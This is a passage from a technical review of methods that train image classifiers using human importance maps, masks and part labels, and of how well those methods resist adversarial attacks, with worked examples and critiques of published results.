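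*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that the 2017 penalty is effective beyond the training images only if the model is very smooth. Its example uses points in a plane whose vertical coordinate is irrelevant, so the boundary between classes should be vertical. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, but weight decay acts on the whole model, so it also weakens the model's response to features it should use.

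Their proof concerns a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its adjustable length scale is roughly how far the input must move before the function's value changes much. They set the derivative with respect to the irrelevant input to zero at every training point. Shifting that input could still change the output, by an amount that is small only when the length scale is large, meaning the function is smooth. The proof relies on approximations and on a much simpler model than an image classifier, but they also analysed a two-layer neural network and found that the possible change grows with the size of the weights.

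Their alternative is to change the irrelevant pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left[\, L(\theta, x_n, y_n) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} L(\theta,\, x_n + m_n\odot\delta,\, y_n) \right]$$

The mask m is 1 on the pixels a person marked irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies it with the perturbation δ pixel by pixel. The perturbation can therefore change only the marked pixels, each by at most κ, which makes this adversarial training against an attacker who cannot change the object's pixels. The weight α scales the second loss.

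Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too difficult, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise, and another runs PGD for seven steps. The third, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest values each marked pixel may take and computes the range of values each later layer could reach. These ranges cover every allowed perturbation but are always wider than necessary, and the method scales poorly to large networks.

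They tested the methods on three datasets. The first is a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image and the two halves randomly swap places. The second is a plant dataset, where the task is to tell whether a leaf is diseased, and the test replaces the background with a constant colour. The third is ISIC, a skin-cancer dataset with colourful patches in about half of the images of harmless lesions and none of the images of cancerous ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the category of images where the model does worst.

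| Training by Heo and colleagues | Decoy MNIST | Plant | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD on marked pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds on marked pixels | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
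| Interval bounds plus gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combined methods do best, and their lead is largest on Decoy MNIST. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant pixels, because the worst perturbation is harder to find when more pixels can change. In their example for random noise, D irrelevant inputs each reveal the answer and one relevant input gives it with variance 1/K. The relevant input gets a weight of K/(D + K), so with K = 10 and 90 irrelevant inputs, it gets only 0.1 and the irrelevant ones together get 0.9. The gradient penalty has a different fault on Decoy MNIST, where it suppressed the network's dependence on the decoy but also weakened its dependence on the digit. Training with PGD plus the gradient penalty takes seven times as long as ordinary training on the skin images.

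These results again concern shortcuts. Heo and colleagues state that their focus is on misleading concepts "rather than robustness to adversarial attacks", and they did not attack their models across all pixels. Although they used PGD in training, the perturbations were meant to be large enough to wipe out the decoy, not to be invisible. On Decoy MNIST they used κ = 3, while κ = 0.1 left worst-group accuracy at 13.6%.

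Even with masks, neither PGD training nor interval training fully stopped the models from using the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted skin colour over the patches in harmless skin images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the PGD-trained model and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the interval-trained model. Results varied by about 17 points between runs, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

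A further test on photographs from six ImageNet categories used a score called relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy when random noise is added to the irrelevant region with accuracy when the same noise is added to the object. Training on labels alone scored 47.9, the 2017 penalty 52.5, and PGD plus the penalty 65.0. A high score suggests that a model relies less on shortcuts, but it may also mean that the model is more vulnerable to attacks. A model that keeps 90% accuracy with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object scores 50. If noise on the object lowers accuracy to 60% instead, the score rises to 60, even though the only change is that the model has become more fragile on the object itself.

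### Keeping the gradient small throughout a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to penalising gradients but no longer measured them only at the training image. Their method finds the place near each image where the marked pixels have the largest gradient, and penalises the gradient there:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\left\| m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\right\|_2$$

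Here f is the model's output and ξ is a perturbation that again changes only the marked pixels. In the carpet example, the penalty now includes the steep slope at z = 0.8 if the region extends that far. Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum by random sampling, by a version of PGD that searches for large changes in the gradient, or by interval bounds.

They also derive a bound on how much the output can change when the marked pixels change. The derivation assumes that a limit on the gradient implies the same limit on the curvature, which is not true in general. The bound still holds, because a simpler and tighter bound holds. If the masked gradient is never larger than g in the region, changing the marked pixels by a distance r changes the output by at most g × r. They argue that Heo and colleagues' method leaves out part of the effect of curvature. This seems unconvincing for the interval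 version, because bounds on the output over the whole region already include any effect of curvature. The case for the newer method is therefore mainly experimental.

The experiments favour the new interval version. On a Decoy MNIST with small corner patches, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% for the 2017 penalty, 88.1% for Heo and colleagues' interval method combined with that penalty, and 94.7% for the new interval version. On the plant images, the figures were 64.8%, 76.0% and 82.3%. On the skin images, the new interval version barely beat the older combination (71.5% against 70.9%), though random sampling reached 78.2%. The experiments also tested for shortcuts on three other datasets, one of them text, but the comparison across all six included no attack on every pixel. An interval bound can guarantee that changes to the marked region will not alter the model's answer, but the method deliberately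 does not penalise the model's sensitivity to the object, so an attacker who can change any pixel can target the object.

Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging a mask so that it covered relevant pixels did the most harm, while shrinking it did very little. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number, and masks on 20% of the training images were enough to suppress the shortcut. Masks made from click maps risk the more harmful kind of error. ClickMe players tend to mark an animal's face, so treating every unclicked pixel as irrelevant would penalise the model for using the body. A loose box around the whole animal is safer, since it only leaves some background unpenalised. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) likewise found that a small number of coarse boxes can reduce reliance on misleading features.

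A model may also replace one shortcut with another. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this but blame it mainly on failing to identify and mask all the shortcuts. That is a reasonable answer for known objects like patches and tags, but not for the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which people cannot see and so cannot mark.

### Teaching the relevant region instead

Tao and Shokri (2025) object in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that penalising a model for using irrelevant features does not ensure that it learns the relevant ones. They add that the classification error and the penalty may pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training. Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, they train the whole network on the labels. In the second, they black out everything except the region a person marked as relevant and record the features that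 the network's early layers compute from what remains. They then keep the early layers fixed and adjust a single added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region.

Across 30 models per setting, the 2017 penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. In one dataset of drawings, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones. After training on 100 drawings, 50 of each animal, the models had to classify plain triangles as foxes and plain circles as cats. Average accuracy was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the 2017 penalty and 81.3% with the two-step method. With 1,000 drawings and nine times as many of one animal as the other, the two-step method no longer beat labels alone. The figures, in the same order, were 83.4%, 82.4% and 82.5%.

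Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent inconsistency with the toy colour images, where masks reduced the data needed about a hundredfold. In those images, the mask left only four pixels and a very simple rule to learn. With a box around part of a drawn head, the network must still work out which shape inside the box matters. The drawings also have no obvious planted shortcut, and the 2017 penalty has helped most when there is one.

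Tao and Shokri asked whether marked regions improve accuracy and consistency, whether models use the suggested reasons, and whether they still do so when other reasons also fit the labels. None of these questions concerns adversarial attacks. The second step could well reduce the influence of the background, but it does not protect against small changes inside the marked region.

### Penalties and attacks on every pixel

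If a person marks every pixel irrelevant, the 2017 penalty becomes a penalty on the whole input gradient and needs no annotation. This version relates much more directly to adversarial attacks, because for a small l2 budget ε, an attacker can raise the loss by at most roughly ε times the length of the loss gradient over all pixels. Shortening the whole gradient therefore weakens the attack, at least while the loss is close to linear. By comparison, removing both carpet weights in the four-pixel example would reduce the l2 length of the weights only from about 2.7 to 2.2.

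Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this idea in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) states the underlying hypothesis that smoother gradients with fewer extreme values should make a model easier to interpret and harder to attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their models resisted transferred adversarial examples, which are images made to fool a different model. They also attacked the penalised models directly, and people rated the resulting mistakes as more "legitimate" than those of other models.

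A transferred attack is unaffected by gradient masking in the defended model, but it is otherwise a weak test because the attacker makes no use of that model. An adaptive attack would be more informative, but neither Athalye and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues attacked this defence.

A later attack on the same kind of penalty comes from KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*. They penalised squared gradients of the loss both inside and outside a box around the object, with a separate strength for each:

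$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_{\text{in}}\sum_{j\in \text{box}}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 + \lambda_{\text{out}}\sum_{j\notin \text{box}}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

Setting the penalty strength inside the box to zero gives essentially the 2017 method, and setting it equal to the strength outside gives a penalty that ignores the box. Comparing unequal with equal strengths should show what the annotation adds. KC and Zhang trained ResNet50, a standard network, on a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. They attacked it with budgets of up to 0.2 per pixel and allowed changes anywhere in the image, which is a real test of adversarial robustness. Models with unequal strengths were more accurate under attack than those with equal strengths, especially at large budgets.

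The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. The training acts on that same gradient, so PGD or a gradient-free attack would have been a much better test.

The comparison also favoured the boxes, because using them allowed more settings to be tried. For each budget, KC and Zhang chose the best penalty strengths for the background and the bird from 196 pairs when the two could differ, but from only 14 when they had to be equal. They chose using held-out images, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. They do not report which pairs they chose, so the most robust models may not have been trained with a stronger penalty on the background than on the bird.

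## Training a model's importance maps to match human maps

A penalty on marked pixels only teaches a model what to ignore. Click maps also rank the parts of the object by importance, and some researchers have trained models to reproduce that ranking.

In the 2018 study that introduced ClickMe, Linsley and colleagues trained a network's importance maps to match human ones. They added attention modules to six layers of ResNet-50. Each module computes multipliers for the features at every location in its layer, so it can strengthen the features of a dog's face and weaken those of the carpet. An extra loss term measured the distance between the module's map and the ClickMe map. This lowered the error rate and raised the agreement between the network's maps and human maps from 64% to 89% of the agreement between two people. On photographs from COCO, the overlap between the attention maps and the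 outlines of the objects rose from 0.03 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match.

However, an attention map is limited evidence of what a network depends on. In this design, some information bypasses each module through a separate connection, so features with low multipliers can still influence the answer. Linsley and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement with people, but did not report any adversarial attacks on the network.

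### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues compared human maps with the input gradient instead, which takes account of every route from a pixel to the output. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the training loss. For each training image that has a ClickMe map, the computation runs as follows:

1. Compute the model's input gradient g, which serves as its importance map.
2. Make a series of copies of g and of the human map φ, each more blurred and smaller than the one before.
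3. Standardise each copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Set the negative values to zero, which leaves only the pixels of above-average importance.
5. Measure the Euclidean distance between the model's copy and the human copy at each scale, and add up the distances.

With the classification loss and weight decay included, the full training loss is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+-\big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+\right\|_2 + L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

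Here P produces the copy at scale i, z standardises it, and the plus sign means only positive values remain. Images without a human map contribute only to the classification loss and weight decay.

Take a single scale and an image of four pixels. People give the pixels importances of (0, 0, 1, 3), and the model's map is (3, 0, 0, 1).

| Step | Human map | Model map |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
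| Subtract the mean, 1 | (−1, −1, 0, 2) | (2, −1, −1, 0) |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 1.22 | (−0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63) | (1.63, −0.82, −0.82, 0) |
| Keep positive values | (0, 0, 0, 1.63) | (1.63, 0, 0, 0) |

The distance is the square root of 1.63² + 1.63², or about 2.31. The third pixel doesn't affect it, because its human importance is exactly average and its importance to the model is below average.

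The blurred copies matter when the model is nearly right. If the model's map were (0, 0, 3, 1), with its peak right next to the human one, the distance at this scale would still be 2.31, the same as when the peak was at the opposite end of the image. Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels gives a coarser copy of each map (a simple stand-in for the Gaussian blur that Fel and colleagues used). The human map and the new model map both become (0, 2), so the distance between them is zero. The original model map becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is 1.41 from the human map at the coarser scale. The total distance over both scales is therefore 2.31 for the near miss and 3.72 for the distant one. Fel and colleagues chose this design because click maps are imprecise, and it lets a model learn roughly where people click without matching every pixel.

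Because of standardising, the distance would be the same if every value in the model's map were ten times as large. Fel and colleagues wanted this because gradients vary greatly in size between networks and during training. But it also means that the harmonizer controls where a model is sensitive without directly limiting how sensitive it is, which matters for robustness. A penalty on the whole input gradient does limit sensitivity, and it needs no human map.

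### Agreement with people in ordinary and harmonized networks

Before training anything, Fel and colleagues measured how closely existing networks' importance maps match human ones. They computed input gradients for 84 networks trained on ImageNet and correlated them with ClickMe maps, on a scale where the agreement between people is 100%. The most aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38%. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, was 22% aligned, no better than a much older design with 63% accuracy. Shrinking the maps by a factor of 4 or 16 did not remove the trade-off, so fine-grained noise in the gradients doesn't explain it. Fel and colleagues suggest that the newest networks may owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet.

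The comparison included networks that other researchers had trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. None of these was more than 38% aligned either, since DenseNet121 had the highest score. A network can evidently become much harder to attack without its gradients closely resembling human maps.

Harmonizing raised alignment far above this level. For a vision transformer (ViT), alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and clean accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet50 also became more aligned and more accurate, while EfficientNetB0 became more aligned with very little change in accuracy. The networks also agreed better with maps from Clicktionary, which they had not been trained on.

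Results from newer networks make the gain in accuracy look less certain. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) harmonized several more networks, including six versions of ConvNeXt Tiny, which had 75.4% to 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and four of MaxViT Tiny, which had 78.1% to 78.6%. These accuracies are about six points lower than those published for the original networks. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) reported about 82% for ConvNeXt Tiny in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, and Tu, Talebi and colleagues (2022) reported nearly 84% for MaxViT Tiny in *MaxViT*.

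The harmonizer is probably not the main cause, since increasing its weight tenfold lowered accuracy by only half a point for both networks. The harmonized networks trained for 90 passes through the data, whereas Liu and colleagues used 300, and newer architectures tend to benefit from longer training. Linsley and colleagues also trained both networks without the harmonizer as controls, but they don't tabulate the controls' accuracy, which would settle the question. The training schedule could also explain the ViT's 4-point gain. Its accuracy after harmonizing was 75.7%, so it started at only about 72%, and a better schedule might have produced the same gain without human maps.

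### Whether a matching map means matching features

The harmonizer trains the input gradient directly, so gradients should match human maps better if the training works. Showing that the model now uses different features requires a test that does not rely on gradients.

Fel and colleagues gave networks the same easy task as their human participants, which was to spot animals in partly hidden, unattacked photographs. They then compared how quickly accuracy grew as more of the important region appeared. The harmonized ViT followed the human curve more closely than the ordinary one, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is the best evidence that harmonizing changes a network's behaviour as well as its gradients.

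Fel and colleagues also estimated where a ViT gets its information, but the result is harder to interpret. A ViT divides the image into patches, and its attention weights set how much each patch contributes to the next layer. Multiplying these weights through the layers gives the estimate, called an "attention rollout". The rollouts correlated with human maps at 0.393 in the ordinary ViT and 0.38 in the harmonized one. So harmonizing changed the gradients greatly but, by this estimate, hardly changed the flow of information between patches. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer affects how a ViT combines information into a decision, rather than where it gets the information. That fits the behavioural test, but it also means a harmonized ViT may still take in plenty of information from the background, which an attacker could try to use.

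Researchers can also train a network to have a misleading importance map on purpose. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, work on salience-guided training, where "salience" means importance maps. They use class activation maps, which show how much the features at each location in a network's last layers add to the score of a given class. The usual salience-guided loss is

$$-\alpha\log p(y) + \beta\,\mathrm{MSE}(h,t)$$

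where p(y) is the probability of the correct class, h is the human map, t is the model's map for that class, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. Piland and colleagues replaced h with a fake map that marked only the edges of the image. Most of the resulting models had maps that pointed at the edges, where there was little of use, and Piland and colleagues describe this kind of manipulation as leaving performance intact.

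If training can move a map to the edges without changing how well a model classifies, it can presumably also move the map to a dog's face without making the model rely on the face. The result is for class activation maps, and input gradients may be harder to manipulate this way. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a map as evidence of what a model uses when the map itself has been trained.

Piland and colleagues looked for the problem in the other class. With two classes, the decision depends on the difference between their scores, so a map for the correct class can be misleading if the map for the wrong class has the same pattern. Subtracting the wrong-class map f from the correct-class map t cancels the shared part. In the manipulated models, the difference map often pointed back at the chest in an X-ray or the area around the eyes in a face. They went on to train models in three ways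 that use both maps:

- Difference salience matches t − f to the human map.
- Per-class salience matches t to the human map and f to its inverse.
- Contrast salience matches t to the human map and f to the inverse of t.

The tests measure how well the models generalize to new kinds of data. The iris models had to detect kinds of fake or altered eyes that were missing from their training data, such as printed photographs or textured contact lenses. The face models had to detect synthetic faces, mostly from generators they had not seen. The chest X-ray test was easier because its training and test images came from the same source. The figures are AUROC scores. An AUROC score is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

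| Training by Piland and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual salience-guided loss | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference salience | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class salience | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast salience | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The new methods did slightly worse on X-rays, and the 0.004 gain on irises is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.09. Difference and per-class salience helped with faces on average, but difference salience lowered the score for faces from the StarGAN generator from 0.376 to 0.348, which is worse than guessing. Every row in the table uses human maps, so the comparison doesn't show how much they help over labels alone. Biometrics researchers also call printed irises "attacks", but these are not adversarial examples in the sense of images with small changes computed to fool a model. Piland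 and colleagues mention adversarial robustness only as something to combine with their methods in future.

### Attacks on harmonized networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on 283 networks, including 14 harmonized ones and four adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, and every photograph had a ClickMe map.

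Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. It does a binary search over l2 budgets, running PGD for three steps at each one. If a budget of 5 succeeds, for example, it tries 2.5, and if that fails, it tries 3.75.

Linsley and colleagues took two measurements from these attacks. Perturbation tolerance is the average l2 length of the smallest change that fools the network, so a higher value means the network is harder to fool. Adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between that change and the ClickMe map. It is high when the attack changes the pixels people consider important more than other pixels.

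Across the networks, perturbation tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.70), while adversarial alignment fell (−0.53). The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA (89.57% accurate), was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained networks, but its alignment was −0.15, so attacks on it mostly changed the background. MixNet-L (78.98% accurate) had an alignment of 0.38. Networks were generally either tolerant or aligned, but the adversarially trained ones were tolerant and moderately aligned, though not very accurate.

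Harmonized networks did better on this trade-off. Attacks on them aligned more closely with human maps than attacks on any other network, and often distorted an animal's face but left the rest of the picture unchanged. A harmonized ResNet50 had a perturbation tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but its clean accuracy was 14 points higher. Linsley and colleagues call the harmonizer "a short-term solution to adversarial robustness".

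That conclusion is too strong, even if the measurements are reliable. The harmonized network tolerated perturbations only 61% as large as the adversarially trained network did, even though the latter was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on l-infinity attacks and tested on l2 attacks. The study also doesn't report a figure for an ordinary ResNet50, so it's unclear how much of the 14.69 is due to human maps.

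An average tolerance is also hard to convert into adversarial accuracy. Suppose the smallest changes that fool one network on five images have sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, while fooling a second network takes a change of size 4 on every image. The first network has the higher average, 5 against 4, but an attacker limited to changes of size 2 fools it on four of the five images and never fools the second.

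Mistakes on unaltered photographs can also affect the average. If a network misclassifies a photograph before any attack, the published search procedure shrinks the budget to almost nothing and records a tolerance near zero. The study doesn't mention excluding these photographs. If it kept them, more accurate networks gain an advantage unrelated to resisting attacks. The harmonized ResNet50 had 77% accuracy, which puts the adversarially trained one at about 63%. Dividing each network's tolerance by its accuracy gives the tolerance for the images it classified correctly, roughly 19 for the harmonized network and 38 for the adversarially trained one, so the harmonized network would be only half as tolerant.

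The correlation of 0.70 with accuracy may also partly reflect image size, because changing every pixel by the same amount produces a longer l2 perturbation in a larger image. EVA takes images 336 pixels wide, whereas many networks use 224, so the same change per pixel is 1.5 times as long in EVA's images. Linsley and colleagues prepared the photographs separately for each network and don't describe a correction for size.

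It is also unclear how visible the changes were. The stated search range ends at 10, yet both ResNet50 averages are above it, with no explanation. The scale of the distances is uncertain too. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 14.69 is equivalent to changing every value by about 10 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but by only 0.04 if they run from 0 to 255.

### What the attack may have missed

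Measured perturbation tolerance depends on how good the attack is at finding small changes. If a three-step attack needs a change of length 15 to fool a network and a better attack needs only 3, the three-step attack makes the network's tolerance look five times higher than it should. Three steps is very few, given that Zhang and colleagues used 500 steps of PGD against "Ensemble everything everywhere" and even that gave a large overestimate of the defence's robustness.

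Harmonized networks call for particular caution because the attack follows the gradients that the training has shaped. Imagine a classifier with one face pixel f and one carpet pixel v, both equal to 0.5 in a photograph of a cat. Its cat score is

$$s = 1 + 2(f-0.5) - 20(v-0.5)^2$$

At this photograph, the gradient is 2 for the face and 0 for the carpet, so the model's importance map is entirely on the face and a person would approve of it. An attacker who follows the gradient must lower f by 0.5 to bring the score to zero, but changing v by only 0.22 has the same effect. Using this attack to measure the model's tolerance would overestimate it by more than a factor of two. Adversarial alignment would also appear perfect, because the attack changed only the face.

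PGD with a random start would move v slightly away from 0.5. The carpet would then have a gradient, and many small steps could find the weakness. A three-step attack is much more likely to miss it. Square Attack could find it without any gradient. The 2017 gradient penalty can leave the same kind of weakness.

It is still unclear whether real harmonized networks have such weaknesses. Fel and colleagues report no tests of adversarial attacks on them, and Linsley and colleagues report no tests with AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients. They justify using PGD by calling it the strongest attack that uses only gradients. But that description applies only to PGD with enough steps to find a strong perturbation, and even then the attack can fail because of gradient masking.

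Linsley and colleagues checked their results with two other attacks. Tolerance to l-infinity PGD correlated at 0.72 with tolerance to l2 PGD. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is slower and takes more gradient steps, on 50 convolutional networks and 50 vision transformers with 100 photographs. It ranked the networks similarly, with correlations of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. These checks make the general trends more believable, but the correlations would be just as high if the stronger attack needed changes only a tenth as large to fool every network. They also mention no harmonized networks in the Carlini-Wagner test, and all of these attacks rely on gradients.

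Harmonizing could plausibly help against l-infinity attacks, whose damage to a linear model depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an l2 length of 2, but their sums are 4 and 2, so concentrating the weight on one pixel halves the damage. Human maps are concentrated, so a harmonized network might benefit. The benefit disappears if training makes the remaining weights larger, and the harmonizer does nothing to prevent that. Concentration alone gives no such advantage against an l2 attack.

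A linear example also shows why a human-like map does not guarantee tolerance. The toy classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives its cat a score of 0.2. The smallest l2 change that brings the score to zero is the score divided by the length of the weights, 0.2 / 2.29, or about 0.087. If the constant in the formula were −0.85 instead of −0.7, the score would be 0.05 and the smallest change would be about 0.022. Both versions have the same gradient, so the harmonizer's distance from any human map is also the same, even though the second can be fooled by a change one quarter the size.

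The appropriate test would be to run both AutoAttack and a many-step attack with random starts on harmonized networks and on controls with the same architecture and training schedule. The controls would isolate the effect of the human maps from the effects of the rest of the training.

### Changes in the places people look

Linsley and colleagues value adversarial alignment as a kind of robustness in its own right. They argue that an attack is less effective if it has to distort the features people rely on, because people are then more likely to notice it or to make the same mistake as the network.

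Part of the alignment follows from the training itself. One step of l2 PGD moves each pixel in proportion to the loss gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2}$$

The attack changes the pixels with the largest gradients the most, and the harmonizer has trained the network to have its largest gradients where people click. With only three steps, the perturbation will usually stay close to this pattern. High adversarial alignment is therefore almost what the harmonizer was designed to produce. It adds little independent evidence that the attacker had no better option, and in the carpet example the attacker had one.

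The measure also ignores the size of a perturbation because it is a rank correlation, so multiplying a perturbation by 0.01 leaves its score unchanged. A faint pattern on a monkey's face can have the same adversarial alignment as a severe distortion of the face, although a person would see only the distortion. The study also doesn't account for the centre bias of ClickMe maps, since it doesn't report the score of a perturbation that is simply strongest near the middle of the image.

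Testing the claim requires showing attacked images to people, and the study's main text reports no such test. Overlap with a click map can't establish whether people notice the changes or are misled by them. Even if people did make the same mistakes as the classifier, this would help only in some situations. A person checking a classifier's answers might catch a visible distortion, but many classifiers run with nobody checking. For those, a wrong answer lowers adversarial accuracy by the same amount wherever the attacker changed the image.

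### Human gaze within adversarial training

The harmonizer changes the gradients directly and leaves the training images as they are. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) instead uses human maps to decide how to perturb the images during adversarial training, to make importance maps clearer and closer to human attention.

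They start from a link between adversarial training and gradient penalties. With a small budget, the worst l-infinity perturbation raises the loss roughly as it would in a linear model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. It pushes many gradients towards zero, which helps explain why adversarially trained networks have cleaner importance maps. Gong and colleagues then replaced the fixed budget with a cost for changing each pixel, and showed that different costs lead to different penalties. If changing pixel i by δ costs δ²/(4εW²), with a separate weight W for each pixel, the attacker's best result is

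$$\max_\delta\sum_i\left[\delta_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\delta_i^2}{4\varepsilon W_i^2}\right]=\varepsilon\sum_i W_i^2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Changes to a pixel with a large W count for little, so training penalises its gradient heavily. If two pixels have the same gradient and weights of 1 and 3, the penalty on the second is nine times as large. Giving large weights to the places people ignore should therefore make the model rely less on those places. This penalty closely resembles the one Ross and colleagues used in 2017, but with continuous weights instead of a mask of zeros and ones.

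They tested the idea on photographs of 200 kinds of birds, 5,990 of them for training, with maps of where people had looked. In practice, Gong and colleagues perturbed each training image by

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,(\max(A)-2A)\odot\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

where A is the gaze map. Suppose three pixels have gaze values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their multipliers are ε, 0 and −ε. The pixel nobody looked at moves in the direction that raises the loss, as in normal adversarial training. The middle one stays where it is. The pixel people looked at most moves in the opposite direction, which makes the image easier to classify.

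This goes further than the derivation, where W² can't be negative. By the same linear approximation, the training loss now falls when the gradient at the most-viewed pixel grows, so training rewards the model for being sensitive there. Ross and colleagues deliberately avoided rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels. The reward may well bring the model's map closer to the gaze map, but if an attacker may change any pixel, including the bird's, it could also make the model easier to attack.

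Ordinary adversarial training didn't bring the model's maps closer to human gaze maps. Gong and colleagues compared the top 5% of pixels in the gaze map and the model's map, and found an overlap of 33.4% without adversarial training and 31.8% to 34.2% with l2 adversarial training at four budgets. Gaze-weighted adversarial training did narrow the gap. Gong and colleagues conclude that networks can use features that differ from an expert's but still help with the task.

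Their robustness experiments, which used ten easy ImageNet categories, tested attacks on the importance maps rather than the labels. These attacks change an image slightly so that the map highlights different pixels. Adversarial training made the maps much more stable against them, but a model with a stable map may still name the wrong object when an attack targets its label.

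## Classifying objects through parts that people labelled

A network trained to match human importance maps can still compute its answer in any way that produces the right map. A part-based model restricts the computation itself, because it must find parts such as a head, wings and a tail to answer "bird". People supply part masks for the training images, and the model learns to produce masks for new images.

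### A classifier that sees only part masks

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues split the task between two networks. The first, the segmenter, scores every pixel for each of K parts and for the background. The second, a tiny classifier, receives only the resulting masks, not the image. Together they have 26.7 million parameters, slightly more than the 25.6 million in ResNet-50, the ordinary network they were compared with.

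The masks are as large as the image, so both versions of the model compress them before classifying. The downsampled model turns each pixel's scores into probabilities and averages each mask over a 4 × 4 grid. Using probabilities stops an attacker from giving a few pixels enormous values that outweigh the rest. The bounding-box model reduces each part to five numbers: how strongly it appears, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in each direction. If a wing mask has half its weight in the second column of an image and half in the third, its horizontal centre is 2.5 and its horizontal spread is 0.5.

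Both networks train together on one loss. With adversarial training, it is

$$(1-c)\,L_{\text{cls}}(x^*,y)+c\,L_{\text{seg}}(x^*,M),\qquad x^*=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{cls}}(z,y)$$

The first term is the classification error. The second is the segmentation error, which measures how much the predicted masks differ from the human masks M. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker tries only to make the classification wrong, but training uses the attacked image x* in both terms. The segmenter therefore learns to find the parts in images that PGD has altered to fool the classifier.

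Sitawarin and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ. Increasing the penalty weight β usually improves adversarial accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

### Two ways to measure the same improvement

Most of the experiments used Part-ImageNet, a set of 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet categories, which its makers sorted into 11 broad groups such as quadrupeds and reptiles. The table gives adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

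| Training | Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Bounding-box part model | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| PGD | Bounding-box part model | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, small β | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| TRADES, small β | Bounding-box part model | 90.8% | 24.1% |

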